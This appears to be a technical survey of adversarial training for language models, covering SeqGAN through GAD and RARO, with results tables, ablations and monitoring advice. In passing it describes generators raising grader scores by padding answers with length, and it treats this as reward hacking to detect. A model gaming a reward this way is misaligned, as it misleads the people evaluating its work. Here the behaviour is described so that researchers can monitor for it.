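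To compare GANs fairly with likelihood-trained models, Caccia and colleagues generated text from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. One model is better than another if it has higher quality at every level of diversity. They built a GAN with most of the improvements published since SeqGAN as options, and searched 300 combinations of its settings. Likelihood training got a sixth as many trials but still did better than every GAN that used reinforcement learning, at every level of diversity, on both artificial data and news sentences.

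In the news results, LeakGAN scored 0.27 on BLEU-5, which measures overlap with real text in sequences of up to five words (higher is better), and 0.51 on Self-BLEU-5, which measures overlap among the generated sentences (lower is better). The likelihood-trained model did better on both at a temperature of 0.8, scoring 0.32 and 0.41.

Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias, which arises because a model trains on real text but generates by continuing its own output, did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training. That conclusion applies to single sentences of at most 50 tokens, and exposure bias should matter more in longer answers.

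BLEU and Self-BLEU have flaws too. Semeniuta and colleagues removed whole topics from a set of real sentences and found that Self-BLEU did not detect the loss. One GAN in their study generated "a young woman is sitting on a into into", yet its BLEU score was within 0.01 of an ordinary language model's. They preferred the Fréchet distance, which uses a separate network to convert sentences to lists of numbers, then compares the mean and spread of those lists for real and generated text. It detects missing topics but is less sensitive to scrambled word order.

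Temperature sweeps became a common test for text GANs over the next two years, but newer work doesn't always include them. Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade text sampled only at a temperature of 0.8, and they did not measure diversity. Some of the adversarial model's lead over the supervised model could therefore come from less varied output, which the supervised model might also have produced at a lower temperature. Bou and colleagues measured diversity when they trained a generator to write biomedical abstracts. The variety of meanings in its output fell at first, then returned to about its starting level.

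### Training without a likelihood start

*Training language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) removed likelihood training altogether. Its system, ScratchGAN, was still a pair of LSTMs, but the discriminator gave the text a score, $D$, after every token. The reward at each position was $2D-1$, which lies between −1 and 1, and each token was credited with a discounted sum of the rewards that followed. A generator could therefore receive some reward for a plausible first few words even if the rest of the sentence was implausible.

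The other main changes reduced noise and overfitting. Each update used a batch of 512 or 768 sentences and subtracted a running average reward as a baseline. The discriminator was regularized in several ways to keep it from memorizing its training data. Both networks used word representations an earlier system had learned from other text, so "from scratch" applies only to their other weights. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added these features one at a time, the larger batch brought the biggest improvement.

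On news sentences, ScratchGAN reached a Fréchet distance of 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a SeqGAN-style model that also had no likelihood training. Fifty ScratchGAN runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical results, and none diverged or collapsed. This shows that adversarial training could be stable, even with small recurrent networks.

ScratchGAN did not clearly beat likelihood training, however. It did slightly better on Fréchet distance across a range of temperatures, but the likelihood-trained model produced more diverse samples by another measure and was better at local grammar. One ScratchGAN sample begins "We do not go the Blues because that I spent in ten months". ScratchGAN also did much worse on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts real text. It scored 154 and the likelihood-trained model scored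 42, although this measure favors likelihood training, which optimizes it directly.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also found that five discriminator updates for each generator update did not work, and that the discriminator soon overfitted on a small dataset. Training against past versions of the two models brought no gain. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) returns to that last idea with larger models, using persistent comparisons in the discriminator's training to stabilize the reward.

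The general opinion of text GANs remained poor after ScratchGAN. *Neural Language Generation*, a 2020 survey, describes them as often unstable and extremely sensitive to their settings, with a discriminator signal that can be too weak to teach fluent language.

### Starting from pretrained models

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, suspected that the discriminators were at fault and replaced both networks with pretrained ones. The generator was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa-base, a text classifier of about the same size. They adapted generative adversarial imitation learning, Ho and Ermon's method for simulated robots, and made three further changes:

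- The discriminator compared a real text with a generated one for the same prompt, and its probability that the generated text was the real one served as the reward.
- PPO limited how far each update could move the generator's probabilities.
- Human-written texts made up 30% of the generator's training batch at first and less later on. Each earned a fixed high reward, which has much the same effect as adding some supervised fine-tuning.

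Wu and colleagues compared TextGAIL with an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. TextGAIL had the better combination of quality and diversity on two tasks with a prompt, which were writing a sentence from three given words and ending a short story. Human judges preferred TextGAIL's sentences by 60% to 35% and its story endings by 61% to 23%. They showed no significant preference on two tasks without a prompt.

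Further experiments on the three-word task showed that pretraining alone was not enough. SeqGAN's method diverged even with pretrained models, reaching a perplexity of 140, compared with 15 for TextGAIL. TextGAIL also diverged without PPO, and its perplexity rose to 133 without the human-written texts. Starting the discriminator from random weights had a smaller effect, lowering BLEU-2 from 16.2 to 15.1.

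The discriminator's pretraining had a much larger effect on what it learned. Wu and colleagues separately tested whether the trained discriminator could pick the sensible one of two story endings. The pretrained one was right 79% of the time, while one that had started from random weights was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the pretrained discriminator was rewarding sensible content as well as surface style.

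Newer systems still use a pretrained discriminator, but some leave human-written texts out of the generator's batch. Bou and colleagues do this because their demonstrations contain only answers, while a reasoning model writes out its reasoning first.

### What has changed since 2025

The most obvious change is that generators are larger and more capable at the start of training. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) note in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that earlier adversarial work on text was limited to small models. Chi and colleagues' largest generator has about 120 times as many parameters as TextGAIL's, and it could already follow instructions. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise start from fine-tuned models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and alternate between updating a reward model and the generator.

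Yu and colleagues' 20-epoch experiment tested how much a good start matters in a small network. Chi and colleagues ran a milder test at modern scale, using a 7-billion-parameter generator that initially scored 48.7. Adversarial training raised the score to 50.8 when one epoch of supervised fine-tuning came first, and to 49.7 when it did not. Unlike SeqGAN, this generator improved even without the preparation. Pretraining probably explains the difference, although no experiment here compares a strong and a weak generator with everything else held equal.

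TextGAIL's experiment isolated the effect of pretraining the discriminator, and Bou and colleagues found that larger discriminators gave better results with the same generator. Chi and colleagues saw no benefit from making the discriminator larger than the generator, but they found that the discriminator needs to be prepared before adversarial training starts. With a prepared generator and an unprepared discriminator, the score was 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from supervised fine-tuning alone.

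The direct tests of the reinforcement learning method come from older work, in which TextGAIL failed without PPO and ScratchGAN improved with larger batches. GRPO should reduce noise further by removing the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts. Chi and colleagues also use about 2,000 answers per update, several times ScratchGAN's batch size. But neither they nor Bou and colleagues tried an older algorithm with the same models, so GRPO's contribution is plausible but untested.

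The tasks have also changed. SeqGAN and ScratchGAN mostly generated sentences without a prompt, whereas recent generators usually answer one, so the discriminator can check whether the answer fits. TextGAIL's clearest gains were on tasks with prompts, which suggests that prompts help, but its datasets also differed in length and subject, which could also explain the gains.

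## The training loop step by step

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) is a complete method for modern adversarial fine-tuning. Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues published it in November 2025 in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, and at least four other groups have rerun it. Distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce the behavior of a stronger one. If the stronger model is open, the smaller one can learn from its token probabilities. GAD's stronger model is GPT-5-Chat, and OpenAI provides only its text, so GAD has to use its written answers.

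### Data and models

The demonstrations are GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Ye and colleagues collected them in advance, so training never has to query GPT-5-Chat. Prompts could be up to 2,048 tokens long and answers up to 1,536. The generators were five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that could already follow instructions.

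The discriminator starts as a copy of the generator with an added layer, called a scoring head, that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model is built in much the same way. The discriminator reads the prompt followed by an answer, and the number at the last token is the answer's score, since only that position can draw on the whole text.

This score can be any number, unlike the probability $D$ of a classifier, so call it $s(x,y)$. With $y_d$ for the demonstration and $y_g$ for the generator's answer, the two models compete over one quantity, the value function:

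$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{s}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_d)-s(x,y_g)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled answers. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the demonstration as the winner of every pair. The discriminator lowers it by widening the gap between the two scores, and the generator raises it by writing answers that score higher. In practice the generator simply maximizes its average score, which pushes in the same direction.

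*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proves that the best possible score under this loss is $\log(\rho/\pi)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group average, so GAD's ideal reward is $\log(\rho/\pi)$. Training on this reward is approximately equivalent to reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\rho)$. The equivalence is not exact because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. This divergence is large if the generator gives answers that the demonstrator almost never gives, but it grows much less if the generator leaves out some of the demonstrator's answers.

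In a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, the demonstrator's probabilities over ten outputs had several peaks, but the generator could represent only one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the generator's probability over all ten outputs, including ones the demonstrator rarely chose, while adversarial training concentrated it on a peak the generator could reach. A small generator trained with GAD may therefore lose some of the demonstrations' variety.

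### The schedule

Training begins with a warm-up. For the first 10 steps only the discriminator trains. For the rest of the first epoch, the generator trains on the demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning while the discriminator learns to score them above the generator's answers. Two epochs of adversarial training follow. Each step uses 256 prompts, and the three epochs take about 2,400 steps. In outline:

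```
collect one demonstration per prompt
discriminator = copy of generator + scoring head

warm-up (1 epoch), for each batch of 256 prompts:
    sample answers from the generator
    make the demonstrations more probable under the generator
        (skip this line for the first 10 steps)
    train the discriminator to score demonstrations above answers

adversarial training (2 epochs), for each batch of 256 prompts:
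    sample 8 answers per prompt from the generator
    score every answer with the discriminator
    advantage = (score - group mean) / group standard deviation
    update the generator with GRPO
    train the discriminator to score each demonstration
        above all 8 answers to the same prompt

every 50 steps, save a checkpoint
```

The adversarial epochs use each demonstration twice, each time against eight new answers from the generator. This requires about 3.2 million generated answers, while supervised fine-tuning requires none. Training the 14-billion-parameter generator took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

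### One update, worked through

Suppose the generator writes four answers to a prompt and the discriminator scores them 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The fourth answer becomes more likely and the other three become less likely, the first most of all.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, give a formula for the size of the change in a simplified model, where the generator only chooses among the answers in the group. With a step size of $\eta$, one update changes the relative probability of two answers by

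$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\eta\,(A_i-A_j).$$

If the four answers start with a probability of 25% each and $\eta=0.3$, they end at about 17.6%, 21.5%, 21.5% and 39.3%. A real update is far smaller. It also changes parameters that the model uses for every answer, so it affects text outside the group. If the fourth answer scores highest because it opens with a direct reply, direct openings become more likely on other prompts too.

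Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so a false sentence in the fourth answer would become more likely along with the rest of that answer. Training can correct this error only through other groups in which answers with such sentences score lower.

The advantages also depend only on comparisons within the group. The two middle answers lose probability even though they scored twice as high as the first. Scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.005 would produce the same advantages, so the best of four bad answers would still get +1.67. Noise in the discriminator's scores can therefore cause as large an update as a clear difference between answers.

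The discriminator is updated next. Suppose it gives the demonstration a score of 1.00. The gaps to the four answers are 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50, which correspond to probabilities of 71%, 69%, 69% and 62% that the demonstration wins. The average loss is 0.39. The update pushes each generated answer's score down in proportion to 1 minus that probability, or 0.29, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. It pushes hardest on the fourth answer, which the generator's update has just made more likely. If demonstrations for other prompts share that answer's features, training on them pushes its score back up. Otherwise, its score keeps falling and the generator is no longer rewarded for writing that way.

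The order of the two updates can vary. *Persistent Negatives* trains the discriminator first and then uses the updated discriminator to score the same answers.

### Choosing a checkpoint and measuring the result

Ye and colleagues graded their models with GPT-4o. For each test prompt, GPT-4o first wrote a reference answer, then graded its own answer and the model's from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The reported score is the model's grade divided by the sum of the two grades, times 100, so 50 means the grades are equal. Differences in grade look small on this scale. If the reference gets an 8, a score of 49.2 corresponds to a grade of about 7.7 and a score of 50.8 to about 8.3.

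For each run, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. GPT-4o scores are also the main reported result, so each reported number is the best of several dozen attempts and probably somewhat too high. The team selected supervised fine-tuning checkpoints the same way, so this doesn't necessarily favor GAD. The length limit also discards checkpoints at which the generator had begun to raise its score by writing longer answers, so the final results don't show how often that happened.

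The table shows each model's score on each test set before training, after supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers, and after GAD. Both methods ran for three epochs. The LMSYS test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, while the other three test sets contain other kinds of instructions.

| Generator | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 / 47.5 / 48.9 | 45.1 / 44.8 / 46.7 | 45.6 / 45.7 / 47.7 | 47.3 / 48.0 / 49.4 |
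| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 / 49.2 / 50.8 | 47.6 / 47.2 / 48.5 | 48.3 / 48.3 / 50.1 | 49.1 / 49.5 / 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 49.1 / 48.2 / 50.4 | 49.4 / 49.4 / 51.1 | 50.0 / 49.7 / 51.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 / 47.6 / 48.1 | 45.8 / 47.0 / 48.5 | 47.0 / 47.1 / 49.1 | 46.9 / 48.1 / 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 / 49.7 / 50.3 | 46.6 / 47.7 / 48.8 | 48.4 / 48.7 / 49.5 | 47.9 / 48.7 / 50.2 |
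| GPT-5-Chat itself | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |

GAD scored higher than supervised fine-tuning in all 20 comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. For the Qwen models, supervised fine-tuning raised scores little or not at all on the three less familiar test sets and lowered every score on Dolly, while GAD raised all of them. When the demonstrations came from the open model Qwen2.5-14B instead and the two Llama models were the generators, GAD scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

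The largest generator scored above GPT-5-Chat on all four test sets. A perfect imitator would only have equaled it, so GPT-4o's scores must have depended on something other than resemblance, and length is a likely factor. On LMSYS, this generator's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat and 319 after supervised fine-tuning. Longer answers can hold more detail, which is part of the grading instructions. Ye and colleagues attribute the length to GAD preserving the original model's tendencies, but this fits LMSYS less well than the other test sets, because the original model averaged only 322 tokens there. The length gap also shows that the generator did not fully match the demonstrations, even though a discriminator could easily detect such a difference.

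Human judges also preferred GAD to supervised fine-tuning on LMSYS prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they chose GAD's answer 52% of the time and the other answer 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. The figures were 68% and 24% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 44% and 16% for the larger Llama. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which would fit a sample of only 25 prompts per comparison. Judges favored GAD for all three models, but the exact margins are not very reliable.

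### Removing parts of the recipe

Ye and colleagues also trained versions of GAD with one part missing or changed. The last column below averages the three test sets other than LMSYS.

| Generator | Training | LMSYS | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| | GAD without generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| | GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
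| Qwen2.5, 3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| | GAD with Bradley–Terry loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| | GAD with cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |

Skipping the discriminator's warm-up did more harm than skipping the generator's, and on the less familiar test sets it left the model below the 48.3 it averaged before any training. Without a warm-up, the discriminator can't yet tell the generator's answers from GPT-5-Chat's, so its early scores are close to random, and GRPO enlarges those random differences into full-sized updates. Without the generator's warm-up, the generator's answers are so unlike GPT-5-Chat's that the discriminator separates them too easily. Skipping it lowered the score by 1.1 points on LMSYS but only 0.3 on the other sets, so most of GAD's benefit on unfamiliar prompts didn't depend on this warm-up.

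Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with cross-entropy removed most of GAD's lead. In theory, both losses lead to the same reward after GRPO's subtraction, because the log-odds of an optimal cross-entropy discriminator are also $\log(\rho/\pi)$. The gap must therefore come from how real discriminators learn. Ye and colleagues credit the Bradley–Terry loss with more stable training. A plausible reason is that it compares answers to the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn a score level that works across easy and hard prompts. *On-Policy Adversarial Flow Distillation for Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) made the same replacement in a video model and found a narrower effect. The binary loss mainly reduced the amount of motion, and the other measures of motion and physics stayed close.

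### Reruns by other groups

In February 2026, Baseten, which sells computing for training and running AI models, described a small-scale replication in *Distillation without the dark*. It used Qwen3-4B as the generator and about 20,000 answers from GPT-5.2 as demonstrations. Training began with 10 steps for the discriminator alone, followed by 100 steps of joint warm-up and 2,400 steps of adversarial training. The whole run took about 10 hours on eight GPUs.

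Baseten made two changes to save memory and discourage padding. During adversarial training, it froze all of the discriminator except its scoring head. During warm-up, it limited the generator's answers to slightly more than the length of the longest demonstration in the batch. Baseten didn't test what either change contributed.

At the start of warm-up, the discriminator scored the generator's answers higher than GPT-5.2's, but by the end it reliably did the reverse. In the adversarial phase, the generator's reward rose steadily, its answers stayed about the same length, and the variety of its token choices fell gradually without any visible collapse. GPT-4o graded the final model above the warm-up-only version and below GPT-5.2. This is evidence that the loop runs and improves a model after a short warm-up, but not that GAD beats supervised fine-tuning, since the warm-up-only baseline had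 just 100 or so steps of supervised fine-tuning.

*Persistent Negatives*, from researchers at Meta AI, includes a more direct test. The team retrained two of Ye and colleagues' generators on the same GPT-5-Chat answers and used three other models to grade the generators' responses. GAD's average lead over supervised fine-tuning depended heavily on the grader. Across the three graders, it was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.1, 2.4 and 1.7 points for Llama 3.1-8B.

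Cui and colleagues tested smaller generators, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. With GPT-5-Chat's answers, GAD beat supervised fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons, and both losses came from the smallest model. They also used tests that need no AI grader. One of these, IFEval, uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. On its strict measure, GAD beat supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (68.4% against 66.9%) and roughly matched it with a 1.5-billion-parameter one (54.3% against 54.6%). On the mathematics test Math500, the smaller Qwen model's score fell from 46.4% to 39.8% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 44.0% after GAD. Only 3.4% of the training prompts involved mathematics.

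Training directly on mathematics with GAD didn't bring large gains either. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on competition problems, with GPT-5.2 as the stronger model. GAD raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam from 24.2% to 27.5%, while a method that used GPT-5.2 to score the generator's answers reached 61.6%. That method has to query GPT-5.2 throughout training, but its scores can reflect whether the mathematics is right, whereas GAD's discriminator only has to recognize GPT-5.2's solutions.

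Even on chat prompts, a simpler method may provide much of GAD's benefit. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled the generator's answers once, before any training. After a short supervised warm-up, it applied direct preference optimization, with GPT-5-Chat's answers as preferred and the stored answers as rejected. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, trained ten times faster and used 27% less peak GPU memory. This suggests that much of GAD's advantage over supervised fine-tuning comes from showing the generator what to avoid, and that a fixed sample of its mistakes may be enough for models of this size.

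### What to record during a run

The average reward is the obvious number to watch, but it's hard to interpret when the discriminator keeps changing. It can rise because the generator's answers have become more like the demonstrations, or because the discriminator has fallen behind. In *On-Policy Adversarial Flow Distillation for Autoregressive Video Generation*, a discriminator with too low a learning rate soon gave nearly the maximum score, without a reliable narrowing of the gap to the stronger model. Baseten's steadily rising reward is ambiguous for the same reason, especially since most of its discriminator was frozen. Five other measurements help to separate the two cases:

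- Discriminator accuracy on fresh answers is the share of new pairs in which the demonstration scores higher, measured before the discriminator trains on them. In one GAD run at Meta AI it averaged 89%, but it fell below the chance level of 50% six times in 748 updates and once reached 41%. During such a dip, the reward favors the generator's answers over the demonstrations. Accuracy close to 100% is a warning that the task has become too easy. It is less surprising early on if the warm-up used other data, as in *TAD* (2026), a method for robots whose generator starts from a different set of demonstrations.
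- Score spread within groups is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, best compared with the spread of all scores at that step. In a GAD run by Cui and colleagues, about 8.5% of groups had less than 15% of the overall spread. Their updates are the most likely to amplify noise.
- Answer length needs comparing with the demonstrations for the same prompts, because a fixed limit misses gradual growth. Length is also an early sign of reward hacking, and in Ye and colleagues' test of a frozen discriminator, answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens.
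- Diversity is easiest to track as the entropy of the generator's token probabilities, which Baseten recorded. Some decline is normal as the generator settles into the demonstrator's style. Sampling many answers to a few fixed prompts, always at the same temperature, shows whether whole types of answer are disappearing.
- An outside measure of quality has to come from something that neither gives the reward nor picks the checkpoint. Verifiers such as IFEval's work for some tasks, and for the rest developers can use human judges or graders from more than one model family. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting results on another avoids the upward bias in Ye and colleagues' scores.

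## Choosing the discriminator's form and size

GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the generator and scores one answer at a time with a single number. A discriminator can instead output a word such as "Real" or "Fake", or reason in writing before it gives a verdict. It can judge the generated answer alone or compare it with the demonstration. It can share its weights with the generator or be a separate, much larger model. Two detailed studies of these choices disagree about whether a discriminator can give a stable reward without a demonstration for comparison.

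### Three ways to produce a score

At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. Its final layer multiplies $h$ by a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the results determine the token probabilities. GAD's scoring head has only one list of weights. Damani and colleagues also add a new layer in VARL, but train it to classify single answers, while Ye and colleagues train GAD's scoring head on pairs of answers.

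Another option is to keep the original final layer and read the score from a label. The prompt tells the discriminator to reply A for a demonstration or B for a generated answer, and the score is the probability of A. If the program allows only these two replies, with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, then

$$D=\sigma\big((w_A-w_B)\cdot h\big).$$

A label probability is also a scalar output, but the weights that produce it come from pretraining. Developers can describe in the prompt what the discriminator should look for. The score may still be uninformative at first. In SGALM, a method covered below, the untrained discriminator gave real examples an average "Real" probability of 0.992 and generated ones 0.985.

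A discriminator can also write out its reasoning and end with a verdict. This lets it work through a calculation before deciding, but it must generate many more tokens for every judgment. The reward is also coarser than one based on label probabilities. Suppose a discriminator would label one answer a demonstration 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. If training samples one verdict for each, the first answer gets the higher reward in 30% of cases, the lower reward in 20% and the same reward in 50%. Label probabilities would put the two in the right order every time. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a preference reward model that checks answers against a list of criteria, uses label probabilities because adding up yes-or-no verdicts can produce many tied scores.

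Written reasoning can make a scorer more accurate without making it a better source of reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared preference judges that reason with judges that answer immediately, using models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a reference judge on creative writing, but the judges that answered immediately trained better generators in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge had different training objectives, and a smaller follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the worse training results.

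These forms usually give one score for a whole answer, but some discriminators score smaller parts. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), the discriminator judges slices of the generator's reasoning and gives brief feedback on each, which supplements a check of the final answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores every token. It also changes the training labels so that generated reasoning counts as good if it reaches the demonstrator's answer, and a demonstration with inserted errors counts as bad. The discriminator therefore can't succeed just by recognizing the demonstrator's style.

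### Judging one answer or two

A pairwise discriminator sees two answers to the same prompt and has to pick out the demonstration. Write $q(y)=\rho(y)/\pi(y)$ for how much more often the demonstrators give an answer than the generator does. The pair could have arisen in two ways, with $y_d$ from the demonstrator and $y_g$ from the generator, or the reverse. Comparing the probabilities of these two cases shows that the best possible discriminator takes $y_g$ for the demonstration with probability

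$$\frac{q(y_g)}{q(y_g)+q(y_d)}.$$

In the earlier example with three types of answer, $q$ is 3 for type A, 1.5 for type B and 0.17 for type C. When compared with a type A demonstration, generated answers of the three types score 0.50, 0.33 and 0.05. Their pointwise scores were 0.75, 0.60 and 0.14. An ideal discriminator therefore ranks the answers in a GRPO group the same way whether it is pointwise or pairwise, as long as every answer is compared with the same demonstration.

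In practice, judging a single answer and comparing two may not be equally difficult for a discriminator. For example, to judge a single answer to a mathematics problem, it may have to solve the problem. Given two answers, it can check whether they agree, and if they don't, it only has to determine which is right.

A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a pairwise reward model that rewards a generator for beating a reference answer. To reduce this order bias, the reward model's training loss includes a penalty when swapping the two answers doesn't reverse the predicted difference between them.

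A discriminator can also train on pairs but score answers singly, as GAD's does. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) tested a version of this with an 8-billion-parameter judge. For each training answer, the method created a second one meant to deserve the opposite label, then trained the judge on both single answers and pairs. The judge's average F1, a measure of classification accuracy, rose by 2.5 points on single answers. However, the judge checked fixed criteria and did not have to keep up with a changing generator.

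### RARO: comparing answers in writing

Cai and colleagues combined written reasoning with pairwise judgment in relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO), presented at ICML in 2026. One language model serves as both generator and discriminator. As generator, it reasons about a question and writes a final answer. As discriminator, it gets the question and two final answers, one from the demonstrations and one from the generator. It reasons about them, then chooses one or declares a tie.

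Reinforcement learning trains both roles. If $v$ is the answer that the discriminator picks as the demonstration, or a tie, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{disc}}=\mathbf{1}[v=\text{demonstration}]+\tau_{\text{disc}}\,\mathbf{1}[v=\text{tie}],$$

$$R_{\text{gen}}=\mathbf{1}[v=\text{generated answer}]+\tau_{\text{gen}}\,\mathbf{1}[v=\text{tie}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On the mathematical tasks, $\tau_{\text{disc}}$ was 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ was 0.6. A discriminator that is 52% sure which answer is the demonstration earns 0.52 on average by choosing it and 0.55 by calling a tie. It therefore does best to call a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure.

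Cai and colleagues introduced ties for cases where the generator's answers match the demonstrations in quality. Without ties, the discriminator would have to guess, and its random verdicts would still reward some answers and penalize others. If it calls a tie every time, all answers get a reward of 0.6 and the generator doesn't change. For poetry, they set $\tau_{\text{disc}}$ to 0.5, so the discriminator gets no more reward for a tie than it would on average for guessing, and has less incentive to call one.

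On mathematics, this arrangement can work much like a verifier. A correct generated answer often agrees with the demonstration, which leads to a tie and a reward of 0.6, while a wrong answer gets no reward if the discriminator picks the demonstration. The prompt also instructs the discriminator to determine which answer is correct, so it starts with more guidance than a model that has to learn on its own what distinguishes the demonstrations.

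### RARO's results

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models, which had not been trained to reason at length:

- Countdown asks for an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. The demonstrations are solutions from GPT-5.
- DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. RARO used only the final answers and discarded the worked solutions.
- The poetry task has about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them. GPT-5 also graded the results, giving each poem a score from 0 to 100 and comparing it with the human poem.

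Besides supervised fine-tuning, they ran three other methods that need no verifier. In rationalization, the untrained model wrote an explanation for each demonstration, and both were then used for supervised fine-tuning. Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) ran for up to three rounds, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and one of the generator's answers as the rejected one. The third method rewarded the generator for reasoning that made the demonstration more likely to follow. For the two mathematical tasks, they also trained with a real verifier to estimate the best achievable result.

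Where the table gives three numbers, they are for generators with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The Countdown generator had 1.5 billion.

| Training | Countdown, % correct | DeepMath, % correct | Poetry score | Poetry wins against human poems, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 / 39.4 / 44.2 | 35.0 / 46.5 / 54.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 / 39.0 / 42.3 | 53.7 / 57.4 / 65.4 | 2.3 / 2.3 / 5.9 |
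| Rationalization | 12.5 | 34.5 / 32.3 / 48.6 | 35.6 / 30.8 / 57.7 | 0.8 / 0.4 / 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 33.0 / 34.2 / 36.9 | 48.6 / 69.8 / 66.5 | 0.0 / 6.6 / 5.1 |
| Probability of the demonstration as reward | 2.2 | 37.7 / 43.1 / 49.3 | 36.4 / 46.9 / 55.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 / 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 / 49.1 / 57.5 | 67.8 / 71.9 / 77.3 | 7.8 / 17.2 / 25.0 |
| Verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 / 55.8 / 66.2 | – | – |

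RARO beat every other method without a verifier on every task and at every size. It scored within 3.3 points of training with a verifier on Countdown but 7 to 10 points below it on DeepMath, where checking an answer often requires solving the problem.

On Countdown, RARO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning depended on how long the generator could reason. Supervised fine-tuning scored 40.7% at every token limit, because it had taught the model to answer directly. RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096.

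The poetry results are harder to interpret because GPT-5 was the only grader and the discriminator was prompted to act as an expert poetry critic. Some of the improvement could therefore come from standards for good poetry that both models had already learned, rather than from the demonstrations.

The trained discriminator can also help choose among a generator's answers. Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which RARO's discriminator judged each pair of answers four times. With 16 candidates per problem, this raised the largest model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. A discriminator at the theoretical optimum could only guess, so the gain is evidence that RARO's discriminator had learned something about correctness.

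### What each part of RARO contributes

Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and tested the 1.5-billion-parameter generator on DeepMath. The full method scored 41.3%. Accuracy fell to 35.9% without the discriminator's written reasoning, 36.9% with pointwise judgment, 38.6% without ties and 39.4% with separate models for the two roles. Removing the replay buffer, a store of past answers for training the discriminator, lowered accuracy to 35.4%.

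Each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of test questions alone, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 2.7 points. The 5.4-point drop without reasoning is about twice that larger error, and the 4.4-point drop with pointwise judgment is about 1.6 times it. The evidence for ties is weaker, and the difference between shared and separate weights could easily be due to chance.

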